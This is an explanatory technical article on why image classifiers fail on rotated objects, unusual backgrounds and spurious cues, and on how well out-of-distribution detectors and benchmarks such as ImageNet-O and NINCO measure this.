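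The failures also occurred in other models. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet's rate is weak evidence of shared failures, because it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The overlap in wrong answers is stronger evidence: 27.7% of ResNet-50's were the same as Inception-v3's, although there were 999 possible wrong classes. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO, failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it could be tested on.

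Alcorn and colleagues then added images of objects in misclassified poses to AlexNet's training set. Its error rate on the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven objects left out of training, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned how those particular 3D models look from odd angles, and little of this carried over to other objects. Thirty objects is a very small training set for this purpose, and Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge that many more might help.

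### Turning an object about one axis at a time

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used a milder test on many more models. They chose 17 objects that a ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy when upright. They turned each object through three full rotations in two-degree steps and drew it on two suitable scenes and a grey background, which produced 27,540 images. Images within 10 degrees of upright served as the baseline, so the unusual poses were compared with the same objects on the same backgrounds.

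All 38 networks were less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 points and an average drop of 29.5. EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student training had the smallest drop. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1K had the lowest accuracy, and those with more training images generally did better. But the SWAG models, pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, didn't beat Noisy Student, which used about 300 million. Noisy Student's training, unlike SWAG's, included rotated and slanted pictures.

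Accuracy was lowest when the object was rotated 90 degrees. Many of these views hide the parts that identify an object, such as the head of a hammerhead shark, and a person would fail on some of them too. The best network also made mistakes that are harder to excuse, such as mistaking a cannon for a harp and a tank for a shield.

The background affected weak and strong networks differently. Weaker networks were more accurate when the object was rotated against an upright background than when the whole picture was rotated, and the best networks showed the reverse. Replacing the background with grey lowered most networks' accuracy but raised that of the best. Abbas and Deny infer that weaker networks use features of an upright background, while the best ones lose accuracy when the object and background don't fit together.

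Abbas and Deny also combined changes. Rotation about all three axes at once cost a further 6 to 16.5 points, and when they shrank the objects as well, the total drop from upright reached 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{rotated and shrunk}) \approx P(\text{right} \mid \text{rotated}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{shrunk})$$

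If the effects of two changes multiply, a network that is right 70% of the time after either change alone would be right about 49% of the time after both. This helps explain why Alcorn and colleagues found much lower accuracy when they varied rotation, distance and position together. It may also apply to ObjectNet, whose photographs often combine several moderate difficulties.

The effect was much weaker on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames in ten classes from CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around an object. Accuracy on these frames was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes from ImageNet-V2, and four networks trained on very large datasets performed nearly equally well on both. But objects such as benches stay upright in these videos, so most of the views that had caused errors are missing. The 5.2-point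 drop may still be a more realistic estimate for everyday photographs.

### People and models on the same poses

Unlike the experiments above, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people recognise the same images as the models, using 51 rendered objects. The test set had 51 upright images, 51 rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 had classified correctly and 45 rotated images that it had misclassified. For each image, people and models chose between the correct name and one of EfficientNet-L2's wrong guesses, so chance accuracy was 50%.

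Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150. A flickering pattern immediately followed each picture to interrupt further visual processing. The participants later saw the same pictures with no time limit, and took two seconds on average.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
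| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP, an image-text encoder | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Given enough time, people were as accurate on rotated objects as on unrotated ones, so the rotated images contained enough information to tell the two names apart. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 30 points when the objects were rotated.

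The selection of images exaggerates this loss, because EfficientNet-L2 had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 had got right and 54.2% on the others. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet-L2's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the two groups were weighted to match that rate, the classifiers would score about 76%. People were nearly perfect on both groups, so a gap of more than 20 points would remain.

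When people saw rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recognising an odd pose takes additional processing, perhaps through signals passing back and forth between brain areas, whereas these classifiers process every image in one pass of fixed length. The brain may also just need time to gather enough evidence. Viewing time wasn't the only difference between the tests, though. People without a time limit could see the two names along with the picture and check each against it, but in the timed test the names appeared after the picture.

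Similar scores don't imply similar mistakes. To compare mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues used error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two observers would reach by chance. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their accuracies and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

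Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of images by chance. If they agree in this way on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another's than with those of people shown the images for 40 milliseconds. For example, all five classifiers mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, while most people got it right. The classifiers also correctly identified some pictures of jellyfish that most people got wrong.

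The vision-language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. Their scores varied far more than the classifiers' did. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored nearly as well as people who had no time limit, while Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on the rotated images, below chance. Like people, these models received the two names with the picture, which may have helped. Gemini's training data may also have contained more rotated objects, or even pictures of the same 3D models, which were available online. Google has published too little about that data for Ollikka and colleagues to tell which explanation is right.

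## What do the errors show about the features models learn?

While building ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of photographs that had fooled their filter models. They noticed several recurring patterns:

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model stretches a class too far | It takes bicycles and circles for tricycles, keyboards and calculators for digital clocks, and thin radiating lines for harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders) |
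| It relies too much on colour and texture | It mislabels some dragonflies, apparently for this reason |
| It treats a typical background as the object | It associates wood with nails, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys |
| It treats a companion as the object | It associates hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and dumpsters with garbage trucks |
| Its answer changes erratically | It gives unrelated labels to different frames of the same swimming alligator |

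This list comes from looking at errors without counting them, so it doesn't show which pattern is most common or how often the same models recognise a shovel without snow. The alligator example is also harder to explain than the others, because no single cue connects a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

### What heatmaps can and cannot prove

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate some of these patterns with heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a picture that contribute to a class's score. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in a late layer with $n$ positions, and $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, the heatmap is

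$$H_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight $w_k$ is large when a small increase in feature $k$ would raise the logit. A bright area over a feeder is therefore consistent with the network using the feeder to predict "hummingbird". It doesn't prove that the network would change its answer if the feeder were gone, because the gradient describes only small changes. It also doesn't identify which property matters, since a bright area over a dragonfly could reflect the insect's colour, texture or outline.

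Changing the suspected cue is a better test. Hendrycks and colleagues altered the colours in a photograph that a classifier had confidently labelled "banana", and the classifier then gave the correct answer. That is good evidence that colour caused this error, though it is only one photograph.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position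 and the number of white pixels all predicted the label, and nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule.

Training minimises the average error, so it rewards any cue that predicts the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels, and 95% of the animals are on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. On either background, the animal is clear enough to identify with certainty in 90% of the photographs, and gives no information in the rest. Three possible rules then have the following accuracy:

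| Rule | Usual background | Unusual background | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the animal, and guess if it is unclear | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Use only the background | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Use the animal, and the background if it is unclear | 100% | 90% | 99.5% |

The last rule is the best on average, so training favours it, even though the first rule does better on unusual backgrounds. It fails on only 0.5% of the photographs, those with an unclear animal on the wrong background. Adversarial filtering with a model that follows this rule would collect exactly these photographs.

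In practice, the evidence from the animal is a matter of degree. If the animal and background are independent within each class, the best rule multiplies their odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid \text{animal, sand})}{P(\text{camel}\mid \text{animal, sand})} = \frac{P(\text{animal}\mid\text{cow})}{P(\text{animal}\mid\text{camel})}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}$$

Sand favours "camel" by 19 to 1. If the animal's appearance favours "cow" by 9 to 1, the model should give "cow" a probability of 9/28, or 32%. That is correct for the training distribution, but too low if the test contains many cows on beaches.

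An ordinary test set has the same mixture of backgrounds as the training set, so it can't reveal the problem. Geirhos and colleagues add that a larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove it, because many of these associations are natural. Cows, for example, do spend most of their time on grass.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random one.

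Pasting alone makes an image harder to classify. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs and 82.3% on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class. With random backgrounds it scored 76.3%, so the wrong background lowered its accuracy by another 6.0 points. Across the five ImageNet-trained models, this second drop was between 6 and 14 points.

In the same study, models trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the images correctly, where chance is 11%. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made a model predict the background's class. This is the worst case over many backgrounds, and a random background causes far fewer errors on average. They also estimate that models need the background to classify about 35% of the images. This figure is probably too high, because it counts images that a model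 got wrong after pasting, and the pasting itself caused some of those errors.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on images of objects with random backgrounds. It scored 17.3 points higher on such images than a model trained on the originals, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the objects. Given only backgrounds, it scored 15%, close to chance. But it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful cue.

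*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) applied a similar idea to training without labels. The methods it studied train a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph. Both versions usually share a background, so the network can match them without using the object. Ryali and colleagues replaced some backgrounds with plain grey or with backgrounds from other photographs. For one method, they also added a different image with the same background and trained the network to tell it apart from the original.

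| Test | Change in accuracy, across three training methods |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | +2.1 to +5.8 points |
| ObjectNet | +1.7 to +3.8 points |
| ImageNet-A | +0.2 to +1.9 points |
| Places-205, a scene classification test | −1.4 to −4.5 points |

The loss on Places-205 makes sense because the background helps define a scene. The gain on ImageNet-R is less obvious, since most of that dataset's difficulty comes from the medium. Ryali and colleagues suggest that somewhat greater reliance on shape may partly explain it. In ordinary training with labels, their method did not improve ImageNet accuracy, which stayed between 76% and 77% at the best settings.

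Ryali and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from ImageNet-A and tested the ResNet-50 used to build the dataset. Its accuracy rose from 0% to only 2.8%, whereas Li and colleagues' cropping experiment had attributed about 17 percentage points to the background. The smaller figure probably underestimates the background's effect, because Ryali and colleagues used software to find the objects, and they warn that ImageNet-A is difficult for this software too.

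### Cues that trigger a class on their own

A feeder can help a model recognise a hummingbird without being enough for the prediction by itself. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for the more harmful cases, in which the cue alone makes a model predict the class. They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbation attacks and split its logit for each class $k$ into a constant and a sum of components:

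$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

Each component captures one way the training images of the class differ. For "hummingbird", one component responded to feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the training images. The researchers also generated a picture for each component by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase $\alpha_l$. If the picture showed a feeder but no bird, the component was suspect.

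One person reviewed ten components for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person checked the suspicious ones. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Classifiers labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeder photographs showed bees, and the models still predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

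From 100 of these features, they built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each. The score for a class is the probability that a model ranks a real example above a photograph that has only the cue:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(p_k(x_{\text{object}}) > p_k(x_{\text{cue}})\big)$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one that can't tell the two kinds of photograph apart scores 0.5. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K scored 0.850 on average. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised this to 0.917, and a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.912. The absolute scores are somewhat low because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four classifiers.

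In the ImageNet-1K training set, feeders appear only in hummingbird pictures, so a model never loses accuracy by treating a feeder as part of the bird. ImageNet-21K has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a model trained on it makes errors if it labels a feeder as a hummingbird.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tried removing the cues after training by subtracting every positive contribution made by a spurious component. The original ResNet-50's score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The correction helped stronger models much less. The vision transformer's score rose from 0.850 to 0.859.

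### Animals in uncommon surroundings

Image-text encoders also rely on shortcuts, even though they learn from far more varied pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a CLIP model's accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that tests designed around ImageNet models could miss the cues that CLIP learns from the web. Their test set, CounterAnimal, uses unedited photographs from iNaturalist. They removed unclear pictures, labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran a CLIP model on the remaining photographs. They kept a class if the model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. Within each class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy"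 group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model correctly classified 97.6% of the photographs of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

The table gives results for this model and some others. LAION and DataComp are collections of image-text pairs from the web, and DataComp is more strictly filtered.

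| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to build the test | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
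| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | ImageNet-1K | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Training on five times as many LAION pairs made almost no difference, whereas stricter filtering and larger models helped. Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues than CLIP models. The table only partly supports this, because the drop also depends on general accuracy. The ResNet-50 and the larger CLIP model trained on LAION have about the same accuracy as each other on both the easy and the hard photographs. In other comparisons between models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs, the ImageNet model leads by a few points on the hard ones. Some of that lead may come from using a CLIP model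 to choose the backgrounds, which would penalise CLIP models just as ImageNet-A penalises ResNets.

The drop may not come entirely from the background either. Vultures were easier to classify in the sky than in trees, but a flying vulture also has a different outline from a perched one.

Wang and colleagues explain CLIP's errors with a simplified mathematical model with one feature for the object and one for the background. They prove that if the background is prominent and nearly always matches the caption, CLIP's training objective aligns the background with the caption. A model trained this way then makes many errors when the background doesn't match. The mechanism is the same as in the cow example, with captions in place of class labels.

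Researchers still use CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) trains on its photos with common backgrounds and tests on those with uncommon ones, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses a training set in which each animal appears on only one kind of background.

### Increasing the mismatch step by step

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested whether accuracy falls steadily as the background becomes less suitable. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, combines 12,321 cut-out objects with 1,137 backgrounds with the original object removed. They measured the mismatch as the distance between the object's class and the background's original class, using the weight vector that a classifier's final layer has for each class. This distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, standardised and averaged over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily with distance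 in all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the furthest.

Accuracy declined steadily when distance was based on how image classifiers represent similarity, but distances from WordNet or from CLIP's text vectors produced quite different curves. Most backgrounds lowered accuracy as the mismatch grew, but some, more often scenes of human environments, raised it.

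Bersch and colleagues also decoded a class prediction from each image patch in a vision transformer and compared it with the model's final answer. In some errors, many patches predicted the correct class. The correct class was among the model's five highest-scoring answers in 98.7% of these "found-but-lost" cases. A rule that sometimes switched to the second-best class, based on how its supporting patches were arranged, corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, though on the same images that the researchers had used to tune the rule.

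In these cases, the model detected the object but failed to combine the evidence correctly. They are a minority, and most of the decline with distance came from images in which few patches predicted the object's class.

### Do measured biases predict accuracy?

If models fail because they use different features from people, then models with more human-like preferences should generalise better. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 versions of ResNet-50. All had the same architecture and no training images from outside ImageNet, but their training methods differed. Gavrikov and Keuper measured three kinds of bias:

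- shape bias, from the cue-conflict experiment
- reliance on coarse or fine detail, from images with one or the other filtered out
- the range of detail in which added noise disrupts recognition, known as the critical band.

They then checked whether ranking the models by each bias gave a similar order to ranking them by accuracy. No bias predicted accuracy on all the tests. Models with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, only models with a strong texture bias improved much, but texture bias didn't guarantee a good score. The most texture-biased model, with a shape bias of 0.13, scored 10.4 points lower than the best model, whose shape bias was 0.17. Shape bias was moderately related to accuracy on renditions and stylised images, but only among models without adversarial training.

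Models that could use some fine detail tended to do better on everything except perturbation attacks, though the benefit levelled off after a certain point. This is the opposite of what we would expect from human vision, since people can hardly recognise such detail on its own.

These are correlations from only one architecture, the one Hendrycks and colleagues used to filter ImageNet-A. A bias could still cause particular errors, but the correlations make it unlikely that correcting any one of these biases would solve the whole problem.

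### Wrong features or too little variety?

Models may make these errors because they learn the wrong features, such as those of feeders instead of birds. Or they may learn useful features but not which ones to rely on, because their training photographs vary too little.

When Barbu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on ObjectNet photographs, its accuracy rose but stayed well below its ImageNet level. The fixed features therefore held some of the necessary information but probably not all of it, which is also consistent with the found-but-lost errors.

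The two explanations are also connected, because the training data influence which features a model learns. The random-background experiment is the clearest evidence, since a model trained on the same kinds of object against different backgrounds largely stopped using the background. The lack of variety in the training data therefore seems to be the more basic cause, at least for errors that involve backgrounds or objects that usually appear together. A model needs training pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, for example, and billions more pictures may not help much if they repeat the usual combinations.

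Variety can't explain everything, though, because a larger model can evidently learn to depend less on the background from the same pictures. When both were trained on the same two billion LAION pairs, CLIP ViT-B/16 dropped 20.0 points on CounterAnimal, while the much larger ViT-bigG/14 dropped only 10.6.

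## Why are classifiers confident about objects outside their classes?

An unknown object, such as a bird feeder, can raise the logit of any known class whose features it shares, like "hummingbird". Ordinary training does little to correct this, because every training image counts as an example of a known class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100% across the known classes, however little the picture resembles any of them.

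Suppose a classifier with 200 classes receives a picture of a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. "Triceratops" gets a logit of 4 and each of the other 199 classes gets −6. The probability of "triceratops" is then

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 199\,e^{-6}} = \frac{54.60}{54.60 + 0.49} \approx 99.1\%$$

A real triceratops might get a logit of 14, but softmax confidence depends only on the lead of 10 over the other classes. Confidence would not fall to 50% until that lead shrank to about 5.3.

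Classifiers also make the opposite error, giving low confidence to an object that belongs to one of their classes. Suppose a dog looks equally like three similar breeds, which get logits of 10 while the other 197 classes get 0. Each breed then has a probability of 33.2%, so the model is much less confident about the known dog than about the unknown dinosaur. Basart points out that long class lists such as ImageNet's make this more likely, because they contain many classes that look alike.

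One remedy is an extra class for "none of these". Hendrycks and colleagues note that this was fairly common before neural networks, but a neural network needs example images of unknown things to learn such a class.

### Anomaly scores and the precision-recall curve

An anomaly score is a number that should be higher for unknown objects than for known ones. For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues used the negative of the maximum softmax probability:

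$$a(x) = -\max_i p_i(x)$$

A user chooses a threshold and flags every image that scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that the user flags. Lowering the threshold increases recall but usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages the precision over all levels of recall. It reaches 100% if every unknown image scores higher than every known one.

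The test combines ImageNet-O's 2,000 images with 10,000 validation images, 50 from each of 200 known classes. A random score flags both groups at the same rate, so its expected precision is the same at every threshold:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} = 16.67\%$$

This is therefore the chance level for the AUPR. A detector can do worse than chance if it tends to be more confident about the unknown images than the known ones. If it ranked every unknown image behind every known one, the AUPR would be about 8.8%.

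### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O

Earlier tests took their unknown images from sources very unlike the training images, such as collections of textures and scenes, or computer-generated noise. A detector can spot some of these from local pixel statistics without recognising any object. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted unknown objects in photographs that otherwise resembled the training images. They used ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet database (also called ImageNet-21K), because its creators had collected all of it in the same way.

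"Natural Adversarial Examples" describes a dataset of unknown classes, made by removing the ImageNet-1K classes, filtering the remaining pictures with a ResNet-50, and selecting clear examples by hand. These classes include "photosphere" (the visible surface of the sun) and "verdigris" (the green coating that forms on copper).

| Model | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on Places365 | 14.88% |
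| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| *Random score* | *16.67%* |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 21.86% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

The ResNet-50's confidence was useless for finding the unknown images, and even DeiT-base scored only about eight points above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training only on ImageNet-1K, because they expect the test to become trivial for models trained on the full ImageNet database. Yet pretraining on ImageNet-21K added only 5.7 points, probably because they then fine-tuned the network on ImageNet-1K, so it again had to choose among known classes.

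They also tried three other detectors, without success:

- An extra branch of the network that learns to estimate confidence scored 14.3%.
- The highest logit, which Basart recommends for long class lists, lowered DenseNet-121's score from 16.1% to 15.8% and raised ResNeXt-101's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Across more than ten models it was slightly worse than the softmax score.
- Training the network to predict how an image had been rotated left the ResNet-50 at 16.2%.

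### Is ImageNet-O a fair test?

The low scores are partly due to how the images were selected, because the dataset includes only unknown objects that the ResNet-50 classified confidently. The results therefore don't show how often classifiers are confident about typical unknown objects. The selection also puts the softmax score at a disadvantage against detectors that measure something else.

More recent results give a rough idea of how much the choice of filter model matters. They use a different measure, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of known images. A detector that scores images at random has a rate of 95%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight networks with 21 detectors each on several datasets. One of these is ImageNet-OOD, which also comes from the full ImageNet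 database. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a manually curated set of 637 classes.

With its best detector for each dataset, ResNet-50 accepted 69.2% of the images in ImageNet-O and 64.1% of those in ImageNet-OOD. Six of the other seven networks accepted a smaller share of ImageNet-O than of ImageNet-OOD. So ImageNet-O seems especially hard for the kind of network used to filter it, though the effect is modest and the two datasets differ in other ways.

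A more serious problem is that some of the "unknown" images contain known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random ImageNet-O images for *In or Out?* and found known classes in 20.2% of those they could judge. Sometimes the classes overlap, as with pickles in the full database and cucumbers in ImageNet-1K. In other cases, a known object happens to be in the picture. Several other popular test sets were worse, and three had known objects in more than half of the images checked.

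Tests for detecting unknown objects can penalise better models when an image also contains a known object. In a picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are a known class, and the test counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that the test credited it with detecting an unknown object.

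A perfect detector should accept about 95% of the images that contain known objects. In ImageNet-O, those accepted images would make up about 19% of the dataset, and all of them would count as errors. EVA02-L, the strongest network on most of the datasets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, accepted 18.0% of ImageNet-O, already less than a perfect detector would. It still accepted 12.3% of the 309 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had confirmed as unknown. The full ImageNet-O can therefore no longer measure progress among the best detectors.

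### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species from iNaturalist, and others include foods and household objects. The researchers chose classes they expected to be difficult but didn't use a model's errors to select individual images.

They inspected every picture themselves, with a vision transformer's five best guesses on screen as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes. They removed any picture that showed an object from these classes, even partly, and any doubtful case. They also read the class definitions broadly. For example, the label for ImageNet's orangutan class includes the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they excluded Sumatran orangutans too because the class is also called "orangutan".

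### Detectors based on logits and features

Most later detectors leave the trained network unchanged and use it to compute a different score. The scores below, written $q(x)$, are higher for known objects, so $-q(x)$ is the anomaly score.

The energy score uses the denominator of the softmax formula:

$$q_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The energy score is 4.0 for the dinosaur in the earlier example and 11.1 for the dog, so it ranks them correctly, unlike softmax confidence. But if the dinosaur's logits were all 10 higher, its energy score would be 14.0 and the ranking would be wrong.

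Other detectors use the features $h$, the vector from which the last layer computes the logits. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from $h$ to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$ in the training data:

$$q_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes, so a deviation counts for less in directions where images of the same class vary a lot. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the mean of all training images. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to individual training images.

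Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features and logits. Most of the variation among training features lies in a limited number of directions. ViM takes the part $h^{\perp}$ of the features that lies outside these directions and turns its length into an additional logit, $z_0 = \alpha\lVert h^{\perp}\rVert$. The factor $\alpha$ puts it on the same scale as the real logits. The score is

$$q_{\text{ViM}}(x) = -\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

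ViM thus adds a "none of these" class without needing images of unknown objects to train it.

The table shows the false acceptance rate on NINCO, averaged over its 64 classes. The last two columns are for ViT-B, a vision transformer, trained in two different ways.

| Detector | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | ViT-B, ImageNet-1K only | ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.4% | 69.5% | 51.9% |
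| Highest logit | 74.3% | 67.7% | 37.8% |
| Energy | 77.9% | 68.1% | 36.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.9% | 73.6% | 62.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.9% | 60.0% | 27.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 69.5% | 57.1% | 31.2% |
| ViM | 78.6% | 69.4% | 32.6% |

No detector is best for every network. The Mahalanobis score gives the lowest error with the pretrained transformer and the highest with the ResNet-50. More training data doesn't guarantee better detection. An EfficientNet-B7 with Noisy Student training was more accurate on ImageNet than the pretrained ViT-B, but its best detector accepted 55.7% of the unknown images.

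Some of the remaining errors are understandable. With the best combination in the table, the model accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confuses with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it tends to mistake for bagels.

Detectors that do well on photographs can fail on much simpler inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain colours, stripes and noise. Each set was a test, which a detector failed if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM and both Mahalanobis scores each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM accepted every completely black or white image, which a broken or covered camera could easily produce.

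### Results from 2026

Newer networks have considerably reduced the errors on ImageNet-O and NINCO. Mahalanobis++, one of the most successful recent detectors, scales all feature vectors to the same length before measuring distances. The table gives false acceptance rates from Rozumnyi and colleagues. They chose the best of 21 detectors separately for each result, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

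| Network | ImageNet-O | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2% | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 31.9% | 24.2% | 69.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6% | 18.1% | 64.4% |
| EVA02-L | 18.0% | 16.9% | 65.0% |

The last column is their own dataset, made from ImageNet's labelling errors. Volkov and colleagues' new annotations had left 2,597 validation images without a class. Two trained annotators examined each image, using reverse image search and a description from GPT-5.4, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 962 images and couldn't decide on 980. The other 655 show identifiable objects from outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

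These images are hard partly because ImageNet's original workers mistook them for known classes. More than half show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as another breed or species. The 65% rate shows that good results on NINCO don't extend to the closest lookalikes. Given how hard these images are, it doesn't mean that EVA02-L would accept most unknown objects in everyday use.

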